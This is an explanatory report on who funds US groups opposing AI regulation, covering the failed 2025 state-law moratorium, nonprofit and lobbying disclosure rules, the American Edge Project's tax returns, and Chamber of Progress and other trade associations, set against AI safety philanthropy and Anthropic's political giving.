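# Who funds the groups that oppose AI regulation, and how their money compares with AI safety philanthropy

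## The groups, their donors and what they must disclose

In the United States, dozens of organisations campaign over how far government should regulate artificial intelligence. Some want light rules or oppose the AI laws that states have passed, and usually describe themselves as pro-innovation. Others argue that advanced AI could do severe harm and that its developers need binding safeguards. Technology companies, venture capital firms and libertarian foundations fund much of the pro-innovation work. A few philanthropies have long funded much of the safety work through charitable giving meant to reduce severe risks from AI (safety philanthropy). In 2026 the AI company Anthropic also began to put large sums into the campaign for safeguards.

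Each camp complains about the other's money. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes the leaders of Leading the Future, a political spending network that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. They described "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and presented their network as the counterforce. A blunter version of the complaint is that a few billionaires bought the whole movement for AI regulation. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the other side six months after Leading the Future did. When it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, it warned that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" that oppose those efforts, according to *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report carried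 by Michigan Public in June 2026.

Whether either complaint is justified depends on who belongs to each camp and how much the law requires each kind of organisation to disclose.

### The fight over state AI laws

The camps divide most clearly over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has been slow to write AI rules, and states have written their own. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Pro-innovation groups say that fifty sets of such rules would crush small companies and give China an advantage. They want one national standard, or at least a pause on state rules until Congress writes one.

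They came close to a pause on state AI regulation in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The Senate considered the package under budget reconciliation, a procedure whose Byrd Rule admits only provisions that bear directly on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal funding. Under his version, states could draw on a $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

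The two sides disagreed about how much pressure this put on states. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a loophole endangered states' access to all $42 billion of federal broadband funding, a sum few could afford to refuse. Cruz's side answered in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee’s AI Provision* that the $500 million programme was optional and would not affect any state law that treated all technologies alike, including laws on privacy and child safety online.

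Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted certain state laws, but Inside Privacy reported that the deal collapsed during the final session of votes. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision, so they never had to decide who had read the text correctly. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since most of the measure's own backers must have voted with the majority by then, but the opposition was still broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side, counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against the moratorium, along with the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Most of these opponents had reasons unrelated to catastrophic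 AI, such as consumer protection and the powers of states, so opposition to the moratorium is not a sign of funding from AI safety donors.

Preemption has stayed on the agenda. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency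 Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) noted in late November.

Despite their rhetoric, both camps appear open to federal AI standards. Public First Action opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", which leaves room for a federal law it considers strong enough. The National Retail Federation, which backed the moratorium, said that a pause would let Congress set standards balancing innovation and safety. The camps disagree mainly over whether states must stop before Congress has put anything in place. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, acknowledged to NPR in June 2026 that he saw interest in federal standards but "little energy being spent on actually writing those standards" before the midterm elections.

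### Who backed the moratorium

The Senate Commerce Committee's Republican leadership published a *List of Supporting Organizations* for the moratorium, which is the nearest thing to a membership roll of the pro-innovation coalition. Its 41 entries include Google, Meta, and the venture capital firms General Catalyst and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which shares an entry with its co-founder Marc Andreessen. Seven technology trade associations also appear, among them NetChoice, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association.

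Ten more entries are think tanks and advocacy groups. The Abundance Institute, the Cato Institute and the American Enterprise Institute produce policy research. Americans for Prosperity and the Libre Initiative belong to the Koch network, a set of foundations, think tanks and campaign groups funded by the industrialist Charles Koch and allied donors. Americans for Tax Reform and the Club for Growth are older conservative groups that campaign mainly on taxes and spending. The American Innovators Network represents startups.

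About a dozen of the 41 entries are business associations from outside the technology industry, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the Meat Institute, the Independent Petroleum Association of America and two landlords' associations. Six are smaller companies, including the data centre operator DC BLOX. Two are individuals: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI.

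The list is a useful starting point, but it leaves out companies that wanted the measure, so absence from it is weak evidence of anything. Microsoft is missing, although Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) named Microsoft and Meta among the big companies for which the moratorium was the top priority. OpenAI is missing too, although Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it had supported a ten-year moratorium. Amazon, Anthropic, Chamber of Progress and the American Edge Project, an industry-backed advocacy nonprofit, do not appear either.

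The groups on the list also endorsed different things. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, praised the $500 million for AI infrastructure and asked for a "predictable national framework". Americans for Tax Reform was as pleased with the bill's sales of radio spectrum as with preemption. The Club for Growth worried that California and Colorado might "regulate AI to death".

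In September 2025 Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee named 25 supporters of his broader AI framework and of the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI developers apply for waivers from federal rules. Its *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework and the SANDBOX Act* includes twelve that had also backed the moratorium, among them Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, the Abundance Institute and Americans for Prosperity. Microsoft was a new addition. Google, Cato, the American Enterprise Institute, the landlords and the meatpackers were not on the new list. The coalition appears to have a core of technology companies, their trade associations and free-market groups, which other groups join for particular bills.

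Neither list shows who pays whom. Google and Meta, for instance, are listed separately from NetChoice, though both are members of it. Adding up the budgets of everyone listed will therefore count some money twice.

### What the law makes each kind of organisation reveal

Donors and companies fund the fight over AI regulation in five main ways. A charity, or 501(c)(3) after its section of the tax code, takes tax-deductible donations. Donations to a social welfare nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), are not deductible as charitable gifts, but the group has much more political freedom. A trade association, usually a 501(c)(6), represents its member companies. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. A company can also lobby in its own name. Allies on the same Senate list can therefore follow different rules, since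 Cato is a charity, Americans for Prosperity is a social welfare nonprofit and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a trade association.

| Vehicle | Donors' names | Amounts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Reported to the tax authority but withheld from the public; public if the charity is a private foundation | Size of each large gift | Total lobbying outlay; nothing on what a gift was for |
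| Social welfare nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | Withheld, except donors who earmark money for election spending | Size of each gift of $5,000 or more | Campaign spending and payments to political organisations |
| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | Withheld, except members that both fund and help direct its federal lobbying | Gifts of $5,000 or more; quarterly lobbying total | Issues lobbied on; campaign spending |
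| Super PAC | Public above $200 a year, though the donor may itself be an organisation | Each itemised contribution | Which candidates each expenditure supports or opposes |
| Company lobbying | The company itself | One total per quarter | Issues, chambers and agencies lobbied, with no split of the money |

*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide for Congress, describes the tax rules. All but the smallest nonprofits file a yearly return, Form 990, and list their large donors on an attachment, Schedule B. Charities must include the names, which the government keeps confidential. Since 2020, social welfare nonprofits and trade associations have not had to submit the names. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), they enter "N/A" in place of each name and keep the real names in their own records in case the agency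 asks. The amounts stay public, so a reader can learn that one donor gave a group several million dollars but has no official way to learn who it was.

Funding is often easier to trace through the donor than through the group that receives it. Foundations and other grant-making nonprofits must list the grants they make, with the recipient, the sum and a stated purpose, so a think tank that names no donors may still appear in several foundations' tax returns. Companies and individuals file no such public list, so the public record overrepresents foundation money on both sides of the dispute.

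A charity may not take part in election campaigns at all, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what it does, a phrase with no fixed meaning in law. For lobbying, a charity can choose a numerical test instead. It may then spend, untaxed, up to 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of yearly expenditure, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million, which it reaches when it spends $17 million a year. Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities choose the test.

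These limits restrict groups less than they seem to, because much policy work doesn't count as lobbying. Nonpartisan research generally doesn't count, nor does testimony that a legislature has requested or discussion of broad issues that doesn't address specific bills. A think tank on either side can therefore work entirely on AI policy and report almost no lobbying.

Social welfare nonprofits and trade associations may lobby without limit to further their purpose. They may also campaign in elections, as long as this is not their primary activity. What counts as primary depends on the facts of each case. The IRS proposed clearer rules for social welfare groups in 2013 but dropped them after receiving a record number of public comments. Congress has since barred it from spending money on new rules.

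Trade associations can also lobby without naming every member that funds them. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) requires a lobbying association to name a member only if the member contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and also takes an active part in planning or supervising it. Choosing the lobbyists or sitting on the committee that sets strategy would count as taking an active part, but "merely donating or paying dues" does not, however large the dues. Many associations publish their members' names voluntarily, but the lists seldom show how much each member pays.

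Companies that lobby directly disclose more. Their quarterly reports name the lobbyists and the subjects, and the spending figures are fairly reliable. GAO, Congress's audit agency, checked a sample of 101 reports for its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) and estimated that lobbyists could document the amount in 94 per cent of all reports filed. But GAO does not look for organisations that should have registered and never did. The reports also cover only federal lobbying, so records of lobbying in Albany and Sacramento have to be found elsewhere. And because a company reports a single total for the quarter, if it lobbies on AI, taxes and privacy, the reports don't show how much it spent on AI.

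Super PACs look like the most open vehicle of the five. Section 30104 of the federal election law requires them to itemise everyone who gives more than $200. But the original source of the money may stay hidden, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explained in 2016. If a social welfare nonprofit gives the money, the super PAC's filing names the nonprofit, but the nonprofit's own donors can remain unnamed. Critics call political spending "dark money" when nobody has to name the original donor. A nonprofit that buys its own election advertising has to name only the donors who earmarked their gifts for political purposes, under a 2018 court ruling that the FEC, the federal election regulator, cites.

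### Sorting the groups and their donors

The usual division of political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" hides real differences, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*, a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute. Gage identifies six factions, two of which spent money under the safety label in the 2026 elections. One fears catastrophe from advanced AI. The other is made up of populists, whose funders include teachers' unions and who object to who controls the technology.

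It helps to classify groups by the policy they seek and donors by whether they have a commercial stake. Groups on the pro-innovation side campaign for light regulation and against state AI laws, while those on the safety side campaign for binding safeguards. A donor has a commercial stake if the rules in dispute could change what its business or investments are worth. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, are commercial donors to the pro-innovation side. The Koch network's foundations also support that side, but as philanthropies with a long-standing libertarian programme. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a philanthropy on the safety side and the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

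Anthropic is hard to classify. Its political money supports the safety side's policy, since it pays for a campaign to keep state laws in force until there are adequate federal ones. But it is as commercial a donor as any company on Cruz's list. It competes with OpenAI for customers, staff and capital, and in June 2026 both were planning to go public. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $1.02 million. By Gage's count, it had given Public First Action $40 million by November.

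That money could reflect commercial interest or a conviction about how AI should be governed. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the industry, told NPR that the political antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Pro-innovation groups have long argued that regulation entrenches established companies, and Anthropic is now one. But the rules Anthropic asks for would bind it too, and former OpenAI employees founded the company amid disagreements over how to build and govern AI that predate the current rivalry. Financial records cannot show which motive is behind the money, and it may well be both.

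For comparing totals, how Anthropic's millions are classified matters more than the company's motive. They belong in a separate column, as commercial money on the safety side. Counting them as safety philanthropy would make charitable donors look richer than they are and hide a corporate interest, while leaving them out would understate what the campaign for regulation can spend.

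## What tax returns show about the American Edge Project

The American Edge Project is a social welfare nonprofit in Vienna, Virginia, that campaigns against regulation of the technology industry. Facebook (now Meta) paid for its launch in late 2019. Since then the group has raised about $168 million and campaigned first against antitrust bills and later against AI regulation. Its six tax returns report its income and spending but do not name its donors.

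### From antitrust to AI

The Washington Post revealed the American Edge Project in May 2020, before the group had run any advertisements. The story, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *Facebook is quietly helping to set up a new pro-tech advocacy group*, drew on documents and on three people familiar with the plans. Officials were then threatening to break up large technology companies, and the group meant to persuade policymakers that Silicon Valley was essential to the economy and to free speech. A Facebook spokesperson told the Post that the company was "contributing to" the effort. A consultant to the group called Facebook one of "a diverse set of stakeholders", according to The Washington Post's *Facebook-funded American Edge waged a war against regulation*, published two years later.

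The first tax return makes the consultant's description hard to believe. Between 10 December 2019 and 31 October 2020 the group received one donation, of $4 million. Facebook had said it was contributing, so the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, concluded in its report on the group, *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* (2022), that Facebook was the sole funder. The Post concluded the same from the tax records. They would be wrong only if Facebook had promised money in May but paid it after October, and somebody else gave the $4 million. That seems unlikely.

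The group's first advertisement, in August 2020, praised technology for keeping Americans connected during the pandemic and mentioned no policy. The group turned to policy in June 2021, when the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies. The American Edge Project published a list of five ways it said the package would let China win. In August it launched a television advertisement called "Who Will Lead?", which showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia with a warning about "overreaching bills". The Tech Transparency Project put the cost of airing it at about $1 million over six weeks. By November the group was running advertisements against particular members of Congress.

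By February 2024, the American Edge Project was using much the same argument against AI regulation. In Facebook advertisements, it warned that rules would harm small businesses and let China overtake the United States, and in one it described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". When a reporter asked about the AI advertisements, its chief executive, Doug Kelly, repeated almost word for word a line from a toolkit the group had published a year earlier: "it matters which country builds the future" (American Edge Project, 2023).

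### Six years of income

Grantable, a company that compiles nonprofits' filings for grant-seekers, includes all six returns in its profile *American Edge*. The American Edge Project's fiscal year ends on 31 October, so fiscal 2025 began in November 2024.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Spending | Of which grants | Donor identified in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.0m | $2.7m | $100,000 | Facebook, inferred from the single gift |
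| 2021 | $34.0m | $21.6m | $277,500 | Facebook, on the word of an unnamed insider |
| 2022 | $47.5m | $46.8m | $107,500 | None |
| 2023 | $31.9m | $30.4m | $313,500 | None |
| 2024 | $24.1m | $34.0m | $247,500 | None |
| 2025 | $26.1m | $28.2m | $160,000 | None |
| Total | $167.6m | $163.7m | $1.2m | Facebook, for about $38m |

The revenue and spending figures for fiscal 2020 match those on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' returns line by line, and the fiscal 2023 figures match those in both Intellispect and Cause IQ's *American Edge*. The totals are also consistent with each other, since the group took in $4.0 million more than it spent over six years and ended fiscal 2025 with $4.1 million in assets.

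The American Edge Project's income peaked in fiscal 2022, while the antitrust bills were before Congress, and has since fallen by almost half. In fiscal 2024 the group spent nearly $10 million more than it raised, which reduced its assets from $16.0 million to $6.1 million. Its revenue for that year therefore understates its campaigning by more than a quarter.

### Who gave the other $130 million

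About $38 million of the $168 million, or 23 per cent, has a public link to Meta. The first $4 million follows from Facebook's own statement and a tax return that lists a single gift. The evidence for the other $34 million is weaker because it comes from one person. CNBC's *Facebook was the main donor to a group that fought antitrust reforms* reported in 2023 that an anonymous donor had given the group that amount in fiscal 2021. Someone who works with the group told CNBC that the money came from Facebook, and asked not to be named so that they could speak freely about the group's finances. An insider is well placed to know, and the claim is consistent with the year before, but no document confirms it.

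Nobody has publicly accounted for the remaining $130 million. Transformer's 2024 article *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* described the source of the $47.5 million from fiscal 2022 as unknown. The headline's "Meta-funded" is accurate for the group's early years but is an assumption for the year the advertisements ran.

The American Edge Project's tax returns don't name its donors, but they suggest that there were few. The group received contributions of exactly $47.5 million in fiscal 2022, $24.0 million in fiscal 2024 and $26.0 million in fiscal 2025. Thousands of small gifts would be unlikely to add up to such round totals, so the money probably came from one or a few large donors. The sizes of individual gifts are public by law and would help settle the question, but the electronic copy of the first return on Siviq has "RESTRICTED" in every field about the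 contributor, including the amount.

Meta lists the American Edge Project on its political engagement page among the third-party organisations it worked with in 2025. It gives no amounts there, and explains only that it works with such organisations on technology policy and sometimes supports their events. The list also includes the Brookings Institution and the digital rights group Access Now, so being on it is poor evidence that Meta controls a group or even gave it a large donation.

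Meta is still the obvious candidate for at least part of the missing money, since it funded the group's launch, still works with it and has been among the most vocal corporate opponents of AI regulation. But other technology companies also stood to gain from both campaigns and could have given anonymously too. Meta's share of the six-year total is 2 per cent, 23 per cent or anything up to 100 per cent, depending on how much proof is required. The 23 per cent figure is the one to use in comparisons with other funders, with the remaining $130 million counted as money from unknown donors.

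### Where the money went

The American Edge Project had no employees in its first year and one in fiscal 2023. Kelly, who joined in 2021, earned $294,000 in fiscal 2025, and each of the three directors received $60,000 for an average of three hours of work a week. Nearly all the rest of its spending goes to outside firms.

The American Edge Project's tax return gives little detail about its spending. The group is well known for its advertisements, but on its Form 990 for fiscal 2023 it reported zero for both advertising and lobbying fees. Of the $30.4 million it spent that year, it listed $28.8 million, or 95 per cent, as "other" professional fees, according to Intellispect. Both zeros could be accurate. A consultancy that buys airtime for a client can bill for it as a service, and the lobbying line covers fees to outside lobbyists, which a campaign urging citizens to write to Congress may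 not incur.

The tax form requires far more detail about dealings with insiders than about other spending. In its first return, the group had to disclose that it had paid $34,526 to an accounting firm majority-owned by its treasurer. In the same return, it described $1.64 million of spending only as "media placement/strategic serv".

The fiscal 2023 return also lists the group's five best-paid contractors, led by the political consultancy FP1 Strategies with $24.2 million and the communications firm Cavalry with $9.1 million. Global Strategy Group received $6.3 million for work that included surveys, and Rational 360 received $3.4 million for "field programs". Together the five received $43.7 million, which is $13 million more than the group spent in the fiscal year. The totals differ because groups report their expenses by fiscal year but their contractors' pay by calendar year. The contractor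 figures therefore cover 2022, when the antitrust campaign was at its most expensive, and can't be compared directly with the fiscal 2023 expenses.

Siviq's *Fp1 Strategies LLC* lists $41.2 million in payments to the contractor FP1 across four returns, and Siviq's *Cavalry LLC* lists $20.8 million to Cavalry. Together, the two firms received at least 38 per cent of everything the American Edge Project has spent. FP1's pay fell to $1.2 million in the latest of the four returns, while Cavalry's was still $4.1 million. The group evidently changed how it campaigned, but the contractor names and labels such as "strat/comm/media" in the returns do not show what the new work was.

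Grants, the only spending the group must itemise, made up about 0.6 per cent of the $28.2 million it spent in fiscal 2025. It gave away $160,000 in 14 grants, with a median of $10,000. Six of the ten largest recipients are chambers of commerce or Hispanic organisations, including the Arizona Chamber of Commerce, the National Puerto Rican Chamber of Commerce, the U.S. Minority Chamber of Commerce and the Latino Coalition. The largest grant, $20,000, went to the Center of Innovation & Free Enterprise, a right-wing think tank. Every grant was for general support, so none of the money can be attributed to AI work.

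The American Edge Project largely kept funding the same groups when it changed its focus from antitrust to AI. All 14 recipients had received grants from it before. Four of the ten largest recipients were in its first list of eight grants, from 2020, either directly or through a parent organisation.

### The charge of a grassroots facade

The Tech Transparency Project accused the American Edge Project of building a "grassroots, bipartisan façade" for Facebook's corporate interests. It said a single party had coordinated the 24 member organisations that warned Congress against antitrust bills. It offered three kinds of evidence.

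The American Edge Project's three directors were Christopher Carney, a former Democratic congressman; Susana Martinez, a former Republican governor; and Bradley Smith, a former chair of the Federal Election Commission. Former senators from both parties led its advisory boards. The group deliberately tried to look bipartisan, but most Washington advocacy groups do the same, and its choices don't prove that the former officials were insincere.

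The payments to members are stronger evidence. Eight of the 24 received grants of $7,500 to $25,000 in 2020, and at least four more, including NetChoice, took money from Facebook directly. Some of the eight then worked publicly for the campaign. The Lexington Institute, a conservative defence think tank, published a 21-page paper on why national security needs a strong technology sector. The last page credited the American Edge Project for the funding, but few readers would have connected that name with Facebook. Over two months in 2021, half the tweets from one grantee's think tank promoted American Edge's articles and polls. Four grantees, including one that normally wrote about drug prices, tweeted the same American Edge advertisement with the same hashtag within two days.

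This agreement seems unlikely to have been spontaneous. But the sums were small, and several recipients were free-market groups that would have opposed the bills anyway. The Tech Transparency Project itself found it natural that one of them, the Center for Individual Freedom, would spread the message. The grants probably influenced how much attention the groups gave the bills, and when, more than they changed the groups' opinions.

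Polling was the third part of the case. Between October 2020 and September 2021 the group commissioned five surveys from the polling company Ipsos and used the results in opinion articles. One survey found that 85 per cent of voters thought technology companies made products that improve people's lives. The watchdog contrasted this with a survey by Vox and Data for Progress in which 59 per cent supported breaking up Big Tech. The two results do not conflict, since people can like a company's products and still want it broken up, but it is a mistake to present the first result as if it settled whether voters support a breakup.

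Michelle Kuppersmith, director of the watchdog's parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability, made a related complaint about Facebook. In the organisation's *TTP Investigation*, she said the arrangement let Facebook "have its cake and eat it too", by advertising its support for new internet rules while funding a group that attacked bills in Congress. Facebook's advertisements endorsed rules on privacy, data portability, election interference and online liability, but left out antitrust, and a company may support some laws and oppose others. The remaining objection is that Facebook promoted only the popular part of its position under its own name and paid another group to argue the rest.

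Kelly denied that the group hid Facebook's backing. He told The Washington Post that the group had displayed Facebook's name prominently on its own front page since launch, and added that the Post might not put Amazon's name on its front page. (Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper.) Kelly is right that the group did not hide the relationship entirely. But the Post discloses its owner inside its articles about Amazon, where readers need the information, while the American Edge Project left Facebook out of its advertisements and opinion articles, which reached many more people than its website.

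Kelly attributed the group's rapid growth to a "keen awareness" that protecting America's technological edge was worthwhile. In 2024 he told Transformer that the group was "running a comprehensive campaign to inform people about the threat to our future", meaning the threat from China. He did not say in either statement who funds the group. Even if its argument about China is entirely right, voters still have reason to ask which companies are funding the campaign.

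### How much went to AI

The best direct evidence of the American Edge Project's spending on AI comes from Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements on the company's platforms, rather than from tax returns. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, counted more than 150 of the group's advertisements about AI regulation in the archive between February and June 2024. They reached between 6 and 7.5 million viewers and cost between $150,000 and $190,000, or about 2.5 cents per viewer. The totals are ranges because the library reports spending in bands. The audience figure may count people more than once if they saw several of the advertisements.

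Many of the advertisements asked people to write to their representatives and supplied a template letter about China's lead in AI patent filings. They did not identify the "misguided legislation" they opposed. The group is not on the Senate Commerce Committee's list of moratorium supporters, but its absence does not establish its position on the moratorium.

These advertisements account for about half of one per cent of the $34.0 million that the group spent in fiscal 2024, and little more than 1 per cent of five months' share of that budget. They also look small compared with the antitrust campaign. The Tech Transparency Project counted $787,000 of Facebook advertising by the group up to December 2021, and the Post put the total at almost $2 million by May 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook secretly funded campaign to kill anti-Big Tech legislation*. If the two counts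 are comparable, the group spent over six times as much on Facebook advertising in those five months as it did on the AI advertisements in five months of 2024.

Facebook spending is only a partial measure of the AI campaign, because the group used other channels too. It placed opinion articles and paid to sponsor newsletters read in Congress, and Transformer reported that the group would be the launch partner for a new technology section at Punchbowl News. The Tech Transparency Project estimated that the group spent $935,000 on newsletter sponsorships in nine months of 2021, several times the cost of the AI advertisements.

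Outside trackers have missed most of the group's spending before. The same watchdog monitored television, newsletters and online archives and found about $5.4 million of advertising up to December 2021. The group's tax return for fiscal 2021, which became available later, showed total spending of $21.6 million. Some of the difference went to salaries, research and legal fees, and the two periods do not match exactly.

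The returns don't show how much the American Edge Project spent on AI, because Form 990 does not require a group to divide its spending by issue. The group used the same sentence to describe its work in fiscal 2020, when it was preparing to fight antitrust bills, and in fiscal 2023. It said it engaged in education and advocacy "to promote the benefits of American technology", which could cover AI, antitrust, privacy or app stores equally well. The documents therefore show only that it spent between $150,000 and $62.2 million on AI in fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined. The upper figure is its entire spending for the two years, and the true amount is probably far from both figures.

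The returns also arrive late. The tax authority received the one for fiscal 2025 on 10 September 2026, more than ten months after that fiscal year ended. On the same timetable, the figures for the year of the midterm elections, when Meta was also funding its own election committees, will arrive in about September 2027.

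## Member lists and lobbying reports of Chamber of Progress and technology companies

Unlike the American Edge Project, some groups that oppose AI regulation name the companies that fund them. One is Chamber of Progress, a trade association. Technology companies also report their own federal lobbying every quarter. Member lists and lobbying reports identify funders better than a tax return that omits their names, but they reveal little about how much of the money went to AI issues.

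### Chamber of Progress and its partners

Adam Kovacevich founded Chamber of Progress in November 2020, after leading Google's public policy team and working for several Democratic lawmakers. The group describes itself on National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* page as a "center-left tech industry policy coalition." The conservative Capital Research Center says on its website InfluenceWatch that the group's purpose is to communicate the industry's interests to Democratic lawmakers.

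Chamber of Progress's funders include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Twitter (now X), Uber and StubHub, according to Wikipedia's *Chamber of Progress*. InfluenceWatch also lists Instacart, Grubhub and DoorDash. Some of these companies develop AI models, while others sell rides, meals or concert tickets and probably care more about employment law. The group works on antitrust, content moderation and self-driving cars as well as AI, so its budget can't all be counted as spending on AI policy.

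Chamber of Progress's best-known fight over AI was against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans to prevent catastrophic harm. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. As a centre-left industry group, Chamber of Progress was well placed to argue against a bill written by a Democrat in a legislature that Democrats controlled.

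Chamber of Progress is not on either of the Senate Commerce Committee's lists of supporters. A group that works mainly with Democrats might not want to endorse a Republican senator's plan even if it liked the policy.

### What its tax returns show

The *Chamber Of Progress* page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit returns covers the group's first five years. In 2020, the group reported $150,021 in revenue and no spending.

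| Year | Revenue | Spending | Salaries as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $10.6m | $6.2m | 10% |
| 2022 | $29.9m | $24.2m | 7% |
| 2023 | $8.7m | $6.5m | 38% |
| 2024 | $9.7m | $8.2m | 32% |

Chamber of Progress's income almost tripled in 2022 and then fell by 71 per cent. Its payroll grew much less than its spending in 2022, so most of the extra money must have gone on something other than staff, such as advertising or outside consultants. The American Edge Project's income also peaked in its 2022 fiscal year, while Congress was considering the antitrust bills. The same few companies most likely paid for both campaigns, although the summary figures for Chamber of Progress don't show what it bought.

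Neither group has raised as much in any year since. If technology companies are spending more to fight AI regulation than they spent to fight the antitrust bills, the extra money had not gone through these two groups as of their latest returns. Chamber of Progress's latest return covers 2024, before the fight over the moratorium.

Chamber of Progress's tax returns contain even less information about individual payments than the American Edge Project's. The group has reported no contributions since 2022. It classed 98.4 per cent of its 2024 income as revenue from "program services", a category that can include the fees members pay a trade association, and the rest was investment income. Schedule B, the attachment that gives the size of each large gift, covers only contributions, so there is probably not even an anonymous list of amounts. The share of the group's income that comes from Google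 therefore can't be determined from the returns.

### Is it a corporate front?

According to Wikipedia, critics have called Chamber of Progress an "astroturfing" corporate front group, meaning that it presents a corporate campaign as a public movement. They object to its opposition to unionisation and regulation. The group says that its corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions", that it does not speak for individual partners, and that it keeps to its principles when partners disagree.

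The charge of astroturfing against Chamber of Progress seems too strong. The group says openly that it is an industry coalition, and anyone can look up which companies support it. The charge fits the American Edge Project better, because its advertisements did not mention Facebook.

But the rule about votes doesn't make the group independent, because a company that dislikes its positions can stop paying, and the group has almost no other income. Its net assets at the end of 2024 were $14.0 million, enough to cover about 20 months of spending at that year's rate. It could survive losing a large partner for a while, which gives the promise some credibility.

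A better test would be a case where the group took a position that its largest partners opposed. SB 1047 is not such a case, because the group and two of its largest partners were on the same side. They may have agreed from the start, since a trade group founded by a former Google executive would tend to attract companies that share its views.

### TechNet, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network

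TechNet describes itself as a bipartisan network of chief executives and senior executives. One of its announcements named OpenAI, the data company Scale AI, the identity verification company Socure and the autonomous trucking company Stack AV as new members. In the same announcement, TechNet's president, Linda Moore, said the group was "shaping policy and public awareness around artificial intelligence", partly through an initiative called AI for America.

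The moratorium list includes TechNet, a trade association that OpenAI belongs to, but not OpenAI itself. A company can have a trade association argue for a measure without putting its own name to it, though membership alone doesn't prove that OpenAI asked TechNet to do so.

NetChoice also publishes its members' names. It spent $60,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, compared with TechNet's $440,000, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. NetChoice is best known for suing states over their technology laws, which doesn't count as lobbying, so its lobbying figure is a poor measure of its importance.

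The funding of the American Innovators Network, the startups' group, is harder to assess. The network and Andreessen Horowitz both appear on both of Cruz's lists, but that doesn't show who funds the network. Small companies are more sympathetic advocates for deregulation than Meta or Google, so it matters who pays for the group.

TechNet and NetChoice don't publish the dues each member pays, so it isn't possible to add a company's dues to its own lobbying spending to get a total.

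### What a federal lobbying report counts

An organisation that employs its own lobbyists files its own lobbying reports. Since 2025 it has had to register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. For example, Neil Hill Global Strategies registered to lobby for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and also has its own lobbyists.

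The law defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and, over a three-month period, spends at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying. An executive who only meets with a senator twice a year doesn't qualify. The spending total in a lobbying report covers contacts with officials and the work of preparing for them. It excludes advertising to the public, grants to think tanks, lawsuits and election spending.

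In its lobbying report for July to September 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) gave a single total of $230,000 and listed its work under three subject codes: computer industry, science and technology, and budget and appropriations. It named the same two lobbyists under each code, one of them a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar. The form has no space for the cost of each subject, but that hardly matters here because the description under every code concerns AI.

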